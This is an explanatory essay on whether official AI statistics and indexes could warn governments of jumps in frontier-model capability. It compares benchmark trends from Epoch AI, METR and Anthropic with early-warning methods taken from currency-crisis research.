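# Do official AI statistics give warning of dangerous jumps in AI capability?

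## What official AI statistics count and why they are collected

Official AI statistics are figures about artificial intelligence that national statistics offices and international bodies produce under set methods and confidentiality rules. Most of them count what surrounds the technology, such as research papers, patents, investment, people with AI skills, and firms and households that use AI tools. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, has worked on AI indicators since 2018. Universities, think tanks and companies also publish AI indexes, which are regular reports or composite scores that gather many AI indicators. Governments sometimes quote these indexes as readily as the official figures.

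Many official AI figures were in print by 1 March 2026. One was the share of people in OECD countries who used generative AI in 2025, which was 36.8 percent, according to an OECD database cited by ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank. Others included the OECD.AI Index, published ten days earlier, and figures on patents, papers and venture capital. Could a minister who read them all have learned that AI systems were about to become much more capable, or that they recently had?

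Capability here means what an AI system can do, not how many people use it or how much its developer spent. The systems to watch are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Researchers measure their capability mainly with benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks on which they score successive models. For years, computer vision researchers used ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that a model has to label. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run AI, or the stock of chips that supplies it. Reasoning models, which have been publicly available since September 2024, are trained to work through long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. A capability jump is a gain clearly above the earlier trend, or a lasting steepening of the trend itself. The jumps that matter most for security are in dangerous capabilities, abilities that could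 enable large-scale harm, such as writing working cyber exploits or helping to make biological weapons.

Economists call a measure a leading indicator if it moves before the event of interest, and a lagging indicator if it moves afterwards. Building permits lead house-building, and unemployment usually lags a recession. Whether an indicator gives warning also depends on its publication delay, the time between the period a figure describes and the day it becomes public. The OECD.AI Index of February 2026 gave scores for 2023 and 2024, so its newest scores appeared almost fourteen months after the end of the year they described. An indicator that moves a year ahead of events gives no warning if it is published fourteen months late, because the events have already happened. Official figures can appear faster than that. The 36.8 percent figure for 2025 was in the OECD's database by 26 February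 2026, eight weeks after the year ended.

### Who produces the numbers

National statistics offices collect the data by surveying firms and households. They promise respondents confidentiality and try to keep the questions stable so that answers are comparable from year to year. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, uses common definitions so that Spanish and Finnish figures measure the same thing. The OECD compares countries across its wider membership.

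The OECD also runs the OECD.AI Policy Observatory, a public website with many charts. The word "official" is harder to apply here, because most of the suppliers the OECD lists for the site's "live data" charts are companies or other private bodies. The table sorts the main kinds of AI data the OECD gathers by what they describe.

| What the data describe | Examples | Where the data come from |
|---|---|---|
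| Inputs to AI | Venture capital | Preqin |
| | Jobs and skills | LinkedIn |
| | University courses | Studyportals |
| | Compute | Oxford Innovation |
| Outputs of AI work | Scientific papers | OpenAlex, Elsevier's Scopus |
| | Patents | Patent offices |
| | Open-source software | GitHub |
| | Models and datasets | Hugging Face, AIKoD, Artificial Analysis |
| Use of AI | Share of people and firms using AI | Official surveys |
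| | Traffic to AI models | OpenRouter |
| Policy | National AI strategies and rules | OECD policy database |

Only the patent data, the surveys and the policy database are based on official records. The OECD's other charts use data that others compiled for their own purposes. Preqin sells its data to investors, and LinkedIn records the skills that its members choose to list. The OECD cautions that its partners' sources and methods may differ from those in its earlier research, and that unsettled definitions can affect the results. Charts published by the OECD therefore do not necessarily meet the standards of official statistics.

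The row on models comes closest to measuring capability, since the firm Artificial Analysis tests and compares AI models. The other rows cover the money, people and paperwork around AI, or how far it has spread. The OECD has also built its own scales, which rate AI against nine human abilities.

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026*, the best-known AI index, comes from an independent initiative at the university's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence and has no official standing. According to AIhub's *2026 AI Index Report released* (2026), the ninth edition came out on 13 April 2026, with nine chapters that range from research and development to public opinion. One chapter covers technical performance, which makes the report a better guide to capability than most official sources. The report is annual, so a minister consulting it on 1 March would have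 had only the previous year's edition.

Governments use it as if it were official. South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT announced the country's rankings on the day the ninth edition appeared (The Korea Times, 2026). Korea ranked third in notable AI models, with five in 2025, behind the United States with 50 and China with 30. It ranked first in AI patents per head.

Stanford's index is one of many. Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) compares nine AI indexes. Indexes of readiness and capacity measure how well placed a country is to build or adopt AI, for instance whether its government could use AI in public services. Indexes of governance and ethics assess a country's policies and how responsibly its institutions apply the technology. Some indexes are regional, including one that covers 19 countries in Latin America and the Caribbean. Nearly all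 of them use the country as their unit of measurement.

### How the OECD.AI Index makes a score

The OECD.AI Index is the most fully official specimen of the type, so its construction is worth following in detail. The OECD (2026) published it on 19 February 2026, after an expert group had met eight times over two years. It measures how far OECD members have put into practice the advice to governments in the OECD's AI Principles, which date from 2019. That advice covers five policy areas:

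- investing in AI research and development
- fostering an inclusive ecosystem that enables AI
- shaping the governance and policy environment
- building human capacity and preparing for changes in the labour market
- international co-operation for trustworthy AI

Each area is a component of the Index and is divided into sub-components with one or more indicators each, 28 in all. In terms of the table above, the research and skills areas mostly measure inputs and outputs, while the governance and international co-operation areas cover what governments do. No area measures how capable the best AI systems have become. The OECD's abstract uses the phrase "measuring national AI capabilities", but this refers to a country's research, skills and institutions. These can grow substantially in a year when frontier models do not improve, and the reverse can also happen.

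To get from 28 indicators to a score, the OECD harmonises the data so that definitions match, fills in missing values, normalises the indicators, weights them and adds them up. Normalising is necessary because the raw units have nothing in common: nobody can add patents per head to a count of AI laws. A common method gives the lowest country 0, the highest 1 and the others a place in between:

normalised value = (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

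The score is then a weighted average of the normalised values. The Korean announcement includes enough numbers for a simplified example with three countries and two indicators. The OECD's own calculation is much larger and may use a different formula, but the same logic applies.

| | AI patents per 100,000 people | Notable models, 2025 | Patents, normalised | Models, normalised | Score, equal weights | Score, 60% on models | Score, 60% on patents |
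|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 14.31 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| United States | 4.68 | 50 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| China | 6.95 | 30 | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.36 |

With equal weights, Korea and the United States tie. Moving ten points of weight towards models puts the United States first and Korea last, while moving them towards patents puts Korea first. The last three columns use the same data and differ only in the weights. Index-makers know about this problem. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024), the paper accompanying Stanford's country comparison, acknowledges that weighting and aggregation attract substantial criticism. Stanford's comparison uses 42 indicators and weights chosen by experts. The OECD tested how robust and sensitive its scores are, according to a summary by NRAT (2026), Ukraine's national repository of academic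 texts.

For early warning, the normalising is a bigger problem than the weights. If all three countries doubled their output of notable models, to 100, 60 and 10, every normalised value would stay the same, because growth at the same rate in every country cancels out in the division. If one American company released a model far beyond anything before it, the American count would rise from 50 to 51, but the American value would remain 1.00. The jump would show up only as a small fall in China's value, from 0.56 to 0.54.

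Statisticians could partly solve this problem by fixing the ends of the scale in a base year, so that scores could rise over time. That would improve the record of how many models countries produce, but it would not show what the models can do. The OECD also warns users to be careful when interpreting year-to-year changes in its Index, because the indicators and data may change.

The Index is also limited to OECD members, so it excludes China, which has the second-largest number of notable models by Stanford's count.

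### What the figures are for

The OECD says the Index is meant to help policymakers find relative strengths and gaps, and to follow progress towards the Principles. It also says the Index is "not intended as a country ranking" and gives no absolute measure of how well a country has done. People will still use it to rank countries, because it puts them all on one scale.

The wider body of official AI statistics has equally practical uses. In the survey behind the 36.8 percent, more than 75 percent of students aged 16 and over had used generative AI in 2025, compared with 14 percent of people aged 55 to 75, which could help a ministry plan adult education. An OECD brief on venture capital sets out steps governments can take to attract investment in AI firms. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* maps where each type of AI chip is available, though not how many there are, so that governments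 can spot gaps in their own infrastructure.

For industrial, skills and research policy, a year's delay is tolerable and worth accepting to get comparable figures, because a skills strategy runs for several years and countries' relative positions tend to shift slowly. But delay can still undermine the statisticians' own aims. An early planning page, OECD's *AI Index*, listed informing the 2024 review of the AI Principles as one of the project's aims. Drafts may have served that purpose, but governments updated the Principles in May 2024, 21 months before the finished Index came out.

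### An early complaint

Whittlestone and Clark argued in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), before any of the recent jumps in capability, that governments were measuring too little of the technology itself. Jess Whittlestone was then at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Jack Clark was at the AI company Anthropic. They pointed out that governments use inflation figures to steer the economy and traffic counts to plan roads, but relied for AI on occasionally convening experts, which they considered too ad hoc and too slow. They proposed that governments build a standing capacity to follow AI, and distinguished measurement, which reduces uncertainty about something, from monitoring, which repeats the measurement to show changes.

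Their list of things to monitor included much that official bodies already count, such as research papers, adoption and spending. It also included benchmark results, the maturity of AI in fields such as cybersecurity, and computing power. The early-warning part of the proposal relied on computing power. They argued that the amount used to build a language model is directly related to the model's potential for benefit or harm, so a government that knew where large amounts were in use would know early who was likely to build highly capable systems. They thought such inputs might sometimes show progress earlier than performance scores.

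They were also unimpressed by the existing country indexes, though for institutional reasons. The bodies that hosted them tended to lack government-level access to data, and some might not last. (Clark knew the genre from the inside, as a co-author of Stanford's 2021 AI Index report.)

Whittlestone and Clark's plan depends heavily on the premise that the technologies of the coming years are already visible in today's research. Two kinds of evidence supported this. Facial recognition and synthetic media had appeared in the open literature for years before they caused trouble for governments, and work on "scaling laws" had found that language models improve predictably as compute grows. The premise is weaker where companies keep their best work private, or where a new training method raises capability faster than the trend in compute would suggest. The plan also deliberately avoided private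 information, so governments would mostly study what any customer could buy, with no privileged access to a company's internal work.

Five years later, *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, makes a stronger demand. It calls for whistleblower protection and mandatory reporting of AI capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles, arguing that a company could otherwise train and release a catastrophically dangerous model without officials knowing it existed. It also concedes that benchmarks often miss important capabilities and that threat modelling is still at an early stage, so a government that collected all this information would still have to work out which results should alarm it.

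## Three recent jumps in AI capability

Testing whether a statistic gives warning requires a list of events it should have warned of. Three changes since 2024 are big enough to use, although the size of the last two is disputed.

| Event | When it became public | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| First reasoning models | 12 September 2024 | A step up, then a steeper trend |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | A step up, largest in cyber exploits, with no lasting change of pace |
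| AI proofs of famous open problems in mathematics | 8 September to late November 2026 | A practical threshold crossed, with no clear evidence of a jump in underlying ability |

News coverage tends to confuse one-off gains, steeper trends and threshold crossings. Suppose capability on some scale follows a straight line, y = c + rt, where t is the date and r is the gain per year. A one-off gain raises c but not r, so the new line runs parallel to the old one, a fixed number of months ahead. A steeper trend means a higher r, so the gap with the old line widens every month. A practical threshold is a fixed height on the scale, such as the level at which a model can write a working exploit without help. Steady progress along the original line will eventually cross it, so crossing a threshold is not in itself a capability jump, though people may start to get hurt at that point.

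A government that planned on the old trend loses a few months of preparation time to a one-off gain. But if the growth rate r doubles, the progress it expected over the next four years arrives in two.

### Putting many tests on one scale

Raw benchmark scores show these patterns poorly, because models soon answer nearly every question correctly and the scores stop rising. The research group Epoch AI therefore combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale of general capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Researchers can then compare two models from different years, even if no single benchmark measures both well.

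The method, item response theory, comes from exam design, where students who sat different papers still need comparable marks. Each model has an ability, θ. Each question has a difficulty, b, and a discrimination, a, which is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a mathematics index on a scale comparable with the ECI's:

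probability of a correct answer = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

When ability equals difficulty, the model has an even chance. Take two invented benchmarks, both with a = 1, and three invented models with evenly spaced abilities:

| | Ability θ | Old benchmark (b = 0) | New benchmark (b = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0 | 50% | 2% |
| Model 2 | 2 | 88% | 12% |
| Model 3 | 4 | 98% | 50% |

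Ability rose by the same amount each time, but progress seems to slow down on the old benchmark, where the score rises by 38 points and then by 10, and to speed up on the new one. In practice nobody knows the abilities in advance, so researchers have a computer search for the values of θ, a and b that best reproduce the scores. To fix the units, Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

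The scores are estimates, and old ones change whenever researchers add models or tests and refit the scale. The AI company Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, which put its model Claude Mythos 5 at 161.3 in June 2026 and at 159.5 by September. The change is well within the error bars, but it means that a new model's two-point lead may disappear at the next update.

METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, uses a unit that is easier to picture, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a revision from January 2026, gives GPT-5 a horizon of 214 minutes, so GPT-5 should complete about half of the software and research tasks like METR's that take a person about three and a half hours. Horizons have doubled repeatedly, so the doubling time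 is the natural measure of how fast they grow.

The January revision shows how much the choice of tasks matters. METR enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 and moved to different testing software. The estimated doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but for models since 2023 it fell from 165 days to 131, which raised estimated growth from about 4.6-fold a year to nearly sevenfold. Most of this change came from the new tasks. METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent. METR considers the new set better, but thinks its spread of difficulty is probably slightly different.

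The measurements are weakest for the longest tasks. The new set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated how long the others take. For Claude Opus 4.5, one of the strongest models in the revision, METR estimated a time horizon of 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729 minutes.

### Reasoning models, September 2024

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models. In the scores that Epoch AI used in September 2026, o1-mini has 136.6 points and the previous record-holder, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, has 130.0. The record rose by 6.6 points in a day, about as much as models without reasoning gained in a year.

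Reasoning models brought both a one-off gain and a steeper trend. Epoch fits separate straight lines to record-setting models with and without reasoning. The reasoning line climbs 14 points a year, and the other climbs 6. In mid-September 2024, the reasoning line was already about 4.6 points higher, or roughly nine months of progress at the non-reasoning pace.

The step was hard to recognise on the day. o1-mini's score fell inside Epoch's 90 percent prediction band for the next model on the old trend, which then reached up to about 137.7, even though Epoch drew the band with the benefit of hindsight. An analyst could reasonably have put the score down to luck. The full o1 model scored 142.7, well above the band's upper edge of about 139, but OpenAI did not release it until 17 December, three months later. METR's horizons could not have helped, because METR published its first set in March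 2025.

A change of slope takes even longer to establish, and analysts disagree about its date. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimated that growth in the ECI accelerated by 90 percent in April 2024, five months before o1-preview, and that growth in METR's horizons accelerated by 40 percent in October 2024. The ECI date may be early because of the method, which fits a line that can bend but not jump and so has to start bending before a sudden step. The 40 percent estimate also looks less solid because METR's revision alone raised the estimated growth rate since 2023 by about a quarter.

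In April 2026 Epoch compared eight curves to test whether progress had sped up. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, the mathematics index, and an index based on WeirdML, a benchmark on which models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The simplest curve was a single straight line. Another used two separate lines, for models with and without reasoning, and a third could break once, at whatever date fitted best. The other five could bend upwards, ranging from a barely visible curve to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. To find the curve with the smallest prediction errors, Epoch fitted each one to the early data only, compared its predictions with what happened over the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the exercise.

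Three of the four measures had accelerated. On those three, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. On the fourth, WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best.

WeirdML is only one measure in four, but its lack of acceleration matters because the other three are concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those fields automatically, so developers can train models on huge numbers of graded attempts. Skills that are harder to check may have improved less. WeirdML may also have missed an acceleration, because it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to reveal a break reliably. Epoch raises both explanations and cannot choose between them.

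Epoch AI also cannot state an exact growth rate, because several of the upward-bending curves fit the data nearly as well as the pair of lines. The best fit describes the break of September 2024 well, but it could not have forecast it, because it relies on the label "reasoning model", which nobody could have applied before such models existed.

### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but declined to release it to the public, largely because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave selected partners access for defensive work through Project Glasswing. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic staff had been using an early version since 24 February, six weeks before the announcement.

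Anthropic's own index draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores do not match Epoch's. In the system card for a later model, Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted a straight line through eight of its frontier models up to Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The line rose 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above it, a lead of about five months (5.8 / 13.6 = 0.43 years).

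In April nobody could tell whether this was a one-time jump or the start of a steeper trend. Anthropic fitted two joined lines, with the break at each of the three preceding models in turn, and found that the later line was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep as the earlier one. The range is wide because all the evidence of a change came from one new model, so a later break spread the same gain over fewer weeks and made the line steeper. The error bars were also large, because few benchmarks were hard enough to measure the model's ability precisely.

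Anthropic cared about the slope because of the danger that AI might begin to speed up its own development. It concluded that this had not happened. After interviewing the researchers, it attributed the main gains to human ideas, but it kept the details secret, so outsiders cannot verify much of this. Technical staff reported that the model made them about four times as productive. Anthropic estimated that this would make overall progress less than twice as fast, since testing ideas also takes compute, and that any such effect would show up only in later models.

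Results from later models suggest a one-time jump. Claude Opus 4.7, released on 16 April, was about one point above the old trend line, within the normal scatter. Mythos 5 followed in June and was about as far above the line as Mythos Preview had been, which Anthropic took as evidence against a compounding acceleration. By September Anthropic had concluded that Mythos Preview had raised the trend line once without changing its slope.

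The April jump may have been real even though Opus 4.7 returned to the old trend. Anthropic conceded that Opus 4.7 was weaker than Mythos Preview, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on the new model, attributes Mythos's lead to its larger size. If so, Anthropic had reached a higher level of ability by building a bigger model, not by finding a faster way to improve. The smaller Opus line caught up in July, when Anthropic reported that Opus 5 was the first Opus model to score above the old trend.

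### How far ahead was it?

Mythos Preview's lead in general ability shrinks when the comparison includes other companies' models. *How good is Mythos?*, a blog analysis from May 2026, uses public benchmark results to estimate an ECI score of 160.4 for Mythos Preview. That is about one month ahead of the industry's trend, with a range from one month behind to 3.7 months ahead. A different choice of benchmarks gives 161.5 and a lead of two months. These leads may be overstated because the analysis dates Mythos Preview by its announcement and every other model by its general release.

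Part of Anthropic's leap was catching up with the rest of the industry. In Epoch AI's data, Opus 4.6 scored 155.0 in February 2026, when the industry line was at 157.1. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro came out sixteen days after the Mythos announcement and scored 161.7. Claude Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 that Anthropic released to the public in June, scored within about half a point of the line. The public ECI frontier had no unusual jump that spring.

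For cyber skills, however, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found a jump. It combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a separate index, which put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

*How good is Mythos?* had reached nearly the opposite conclusion a month earlier. Its best evidence was CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 historical software flaws that a model must trigger from a description. Mythos Preview scored 83.1 percent, almost exactly on the earlier trend, and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8 percent. The analysis then calculated each model's lead on several cyber tests and took the median. The median lead was 0.75 months for Mythos Preview, and only 2.6 months at the optimistic end of the range. It was 1.36 months for GPT-5.5, which cost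 four to five times less per unit of text.

Two problems weaken the sceptical case. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, while Glasswing partners received a much stronger one. CyberGym also had little room left to show improvement. Epoch found that about 5 percent of its descriptions were too vague, and suspected that the highest achievable score was even lower than this implied. By July, Anthropic had dropped the benchmark as saturated.

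Under the item-response formula, the same gain in score implies a larger gain in ability when the ceiling on scores is lower. If the highest achievable score is 100 percent, the gap between 81.8 and 83.1 percent corresponds to 0.09 units of ability. If faulty questions hold the maximum at 85 percent, a figure chosen only for illustration, the same gap corresponds to 0.54 units, six times as much.

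The two models did score differently on two newer and harder tests, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which account for much of the seven-month lead. On balance the evidence favours a real jump in writing exploits, though its size is very uncertain, with an interval from 3 to 13 months.

Finding flaws is a separate skill, and a jump there is doubtful. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded rose steeply after the announcement, but so did spending on finding them. The security startup AISLE reported that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. When Mythos Preview examined curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already checked, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview improved on them mainly by raising fewer false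 alarms and judging severity better.

### The proofs of autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that the proof solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, and that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, October 2026) reports that OpenAI's models then proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. On 20 November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that the fluid equations can produce infinite speeds even without an outside force, as Terence Tao (November 2026) described in *Unforced Euler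 singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...*. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared the same month.

Steady improvement could also produce a run like this, even though it looks like a jump. While a model's ability is far below a problem's difficulty, its chance of success is tiny, and each equal gain in ability multiplies that chance by roughly the same factor. If 10,000 agents try independently and each has one chance in 100,000, the group succeeds about 10 percent of the time. At one chance in 10,000 it succeeds 63 percent of the time, and at one in 1,000 it almost never fails. Two equal gains in each agent's ability therefore take the group from probable failure to near-certain success. This is only a sketch, because real agents share their work, but it also shows that a company can get a similar effect by paying for more agents.

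Public data on general ability showed no jump before the fluid-flow proof. Claude Fable 5 set the ECI record of 162.5 on 9 June, and no model in Epoch AI's data had beaten it by 1 September, a week before the proof. Epoch's trend line had by then reached about 165, so anyone relying on the index would have thought progress was slightly behind trend.

The evidence for a jump is that the proofs covered many fields in a short time, and that OpenAI may have used models stronger than any in Epoch's data. Human help also makes it harder to tell how much the models had improved. Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method behind its September proof after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and Alpöge, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. Comparing the models behind the proofs with their predecessors, on equally hard problems and with the same budget, would settle whether there was a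 jump. Without that comparison, the safer reading is that capability had been rising steeply since 2024 and became high enough for everyone to notice.

### Which changes brought danger

Of the three events, only Mythos Preview directly brought a dangerous capability. Reasoning models raised general ability, especially in programming and mathematics, which contributed to later cyber skills. A proof about fluids or prime numbers harms nobody, but it shows how much difficult work a large team of agents can now do without people.

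A modest gain in general ability can also bring a large gain in dangerous ability. ExploitBench tests models on 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and awards up to 16 marks for progress towards a working attack. In tests that Anthropic reported in July 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 5.6 marks and Claude Opus 5, released two months later, averaged 10.1. Opus 4.8 completed 2 full exploits in about 410 attempts, and Opus 5 completed 99. The two models are less than four points apart on the ECI, and Anthropic had not deliberately trained Opus 5 on cybersecurity.

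The timing was different again in biology. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview left the risk from biological weapons much as it had been, despite the model's large step in general ability. Two months later, in June, Mythos 5 scored only 2.4 points higher on the company's general index, which was not an unusual gain. Yet Anthropic reported significant gains in its biological and chemical tests and placed the model near its threshold for helping to create novel weapons.

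## How to test whether an indicator gives warning

Economists faced a similar problem after currencies collapsed in Europe in 1992, in Mexico in 1994 and across Asia in 1997. They searched published statistics for figures that had moved beforehand. *Leading indicators of currency crises* (Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart, 1998) proposed a simple test called the signals approach. It needs only a threshold and a count of alarms, so analysts can apply it to AI patents or chip sales as easily as to exports.

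### Counting true and false alarms

The analyst chooses an indicator, a threshold and a window. Each time the indicator passes its threshold, that counts as a signal that a crisis will follow within the window, which Kaminsky and colleagues set at 24 months. With capability jumps in place of currency crises, every month or quarter belongs in one of four cells:

| | A jump follows within the window | No jump follows |
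|---|---|---|
| Indicator past its threshold | A: true alarm | B: false alarm |
| Indicator short of its threshold | C: missed jump | D: correct silence |

The four counts give the noise-to-signal ratio:

noise-to-signal ratio = [B ÷ (B + D)] ÷ [A ÷ (A + C)]

The score is the share of quiet periods in which the indicator signalled, divided by the share of periods before a jump in which it signalled. An indicator that never raises a false alarm scores 0. One that signals as often in quiet periods as before jumps scores 1 and is useless. This includes an indicator that always signals, even though it never misses a jump.

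A low threshold produces many false alarms and a high one misses many crises. Edison (2000), in *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?*, tried a range of thresholds for each indicator and kept the one with the lowest ratio. The thresholds were percentiles of each country's own history, because the same movement can be routine in one country and alarming in another. For example, a loss of foreign reserves had to reach about 9 percent to rank in the worst tenth of Thailand's record, but almost 50 percent to do so in Mexico's.

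Edison also measured most indicators as percentage changes over the previous year. This matters a great deal for AI because many of the figures rise almost every year. Their levels keep setting records, so they would be above any percentile threshold nearly all the time. The test should therefore check whether their growth was unusual.

An indicator can have a good ratio and still miss many crises. In Edison's data, the real exchange rate, which shows whether a currency is overvalued once prices are taken into account, had the best ratio but ranked only fifteenth by the share of crises it caught. It had signalled for months on end before some crises, which raised its count of true alarms, but had not signalled at all before many others. A test should therefore report the share of jumps caught alongside the ratio.

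### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that a jump occurs in 10 percent of quarters, and that an indicator catches 80 percent of them and raises a false alarm in 20 percent of the other quarters. Most people would call that a good indicator. In 100 quarters there are 10 jumps, of which it catches 8 (A) and misses 2 (C). In the remaining 90 quarters it raises 18 false alarms (B) and correctly stays silent 72 times (D). That makes 26 alarms, of which 8 are true:

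8 ÷ (8 + 18) = 31 percent

More than two-thirds of the alarms are false, because quiet quarters outnumber the others nine to one. The same result can be calculated from the noise-to-signal ratio, which is 0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.25. Dividing the odds of a jump before an alarm by this ratio gives the odds after it, so odds of 1 to 9 become 4 to 9. For alarms to be right more often than wrong, the ratio would have to be below one-ninth, or about 0.11.

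A rate of 10 percent is close to the observed rate if only the arrival of reasoning models counts as a jump. In that case, a jump occurred in one of the eleven complete quarters between the start of 2024 and the end of September 2026, or 9 percent. If Mythos Preview and the mathematical proofs also count, the rate is 27 percent, and the same indicator's alarms would be right about 60 percent of the time. How far anyone should trust an alarm therefore depends partly on what counts as a jump.

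A ratio of 0.25 is also about the best the currency researchers achieved. In data from 1970 to April 1995, Berg and Pattillo (1999), in *Are Currency Crises Predictable?*, found a ratio of 0.25 for the real exchange rate, their best indicator. They then tested how the method would have performed in the later Asian crisis. They combined the indicators into a single probability of crisis and counted an alarm whenever it exceeded 25 percent.

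Between May 1995 and December 1997 this produced 83 alarms, each for one country in one month, and 52 of them were false. It also missed 91 of the 122 country-months that came before a crisis. Those counts give a ratio of about 0.6. The alarms were better than guesswork, since a crisis followed 37 percent of them but only 24 percent of the country-months without an alarm. The other two models in the study gave no useful forecasts.

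### Using only what was public

Berg and Pattillo used only information that a forecaster could have had at the time. Someone setting thresholds in April 1997 could use the indicators only up to April 1995, because for any later month the 24-month window was still open and nobody could say whether its signals were true or false. According to *On the Evaluation of Early Warning Models for Financial Crises*, earlier researchers had often chosen indicators and models after a crisis to explain it, and so overstated how well these could predict the next one.

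Revisions to the data can create the same illusion. *Forecasting with Real-Time Macroeconomic Data* (Croushore, 2005) gives the example of the US government's index of leading indicators, which was designed to turn down before recessions. A recession began in November 1973, but the index published in September 1974, ten months later, was still rising fairly steadily. The Commerce Department later revised the data and, more importantly, changed how it built the index. The version published in December 1989 predicts the 1973 recession well.

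Economists use the word "vintage" for the data as they stood on a given date. A fair test of an AI statistic uses the vintage that was public before the jump and bases the threshold for a warning on still earlier figures. A series since extended backwards, or rebuilt with a better definition of "AI", does not show what a minister could have seen at the time.

Capability measures have vintages too, since METR and Epoch AI both revise their estimates for old models. It makes sense to use the latest vintage to decide when a jump happened, since the aim is to get the history right. But a rival forecast based on METR's or Epoch's data has to use the vintage available when the forecast was made.

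### Subtracting the delays

An indicator can move well ahead of a jump and still be no use, because two delays eat into its lead. One is the publication delay. What remains after it is the usable lead time, counted from the day the signal becomes public to the day of the event. The other is the time a government needs to do something about it:

margin = lead − publication delay − time needed to respond

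If the margin is negative, the warning comes too late. One example combines an invented annual statistic on AI data centre spending with the real dates for Mythos Preview. In this example, a government needs six months to set up a testing team and plan emergency repairs to its software.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2024 | The year that the figure describes ends, with growth in spending above the threshold |
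| 30 September 2025 | The statistics office publishes the figure, and the government starts to prepare |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic staff begin using an early version of Mythos Preview |
| 30 March 2026 | The government is ready |
| 7 April 2026 | Anthropic announces the model |

The lead is a little over fifteen months. Publication takes nine months and preparation six, which leaves a margin of eight days. If the danger began when staff first used the model, for instance because someone could have stolen it then, the government was five weeks late.

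Officials may also hesitate to act on one unusual figure. If they waited for the next annual figure to confirm it, they would get that figure on 30 September 2026, almost six months after the announcement. Publishing within three months of the year's end would add six months to the margin, even if the indicator became no better at prediction.

Research on banking crises specifies how early a warning should arrive. *Improving EWIs for banking crises* (Drehmann and Juselius, 2012), a draft from the Bank for International Settlements, argues that a signal should arrive at least one and a half to two years before a crisis. This is because data come out late, policymakers watch a trend for a while before they act, and banks get a year to comply when a regulator tells them to hold more capital. Coudert and Idier (2017) ask for one to three years, and add that raising capital requirements just before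 a crisis would make matters worse. AI policy has no agreed lead time. Warning hospitals to update their software takes days and passing a law takes at least months, so an indicator may leave enough time for the warning but not for the law.

Signals can also come too early. Drehmann and Juselius set an outer limit of five years, because booms are popular and a warning issued long before the trouble starts loses support. They also prefer an indicator that stays past its threshold, because one that keeps crossing it in both directions leaves policymakers unsure whether to act.

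### The rival: a straight line

Even an indicator that passes these tests may give a government no new information. It should have to outperform a simple forecast, but accuracy is the wrong measure for comparing them. In the example with 100 quarters, the indicator was right 80 times, counting both true alarms and quarters when it correctly gave no alarm. A forecast of no jump every quarter would have been right 90 times but would have missed every jump.

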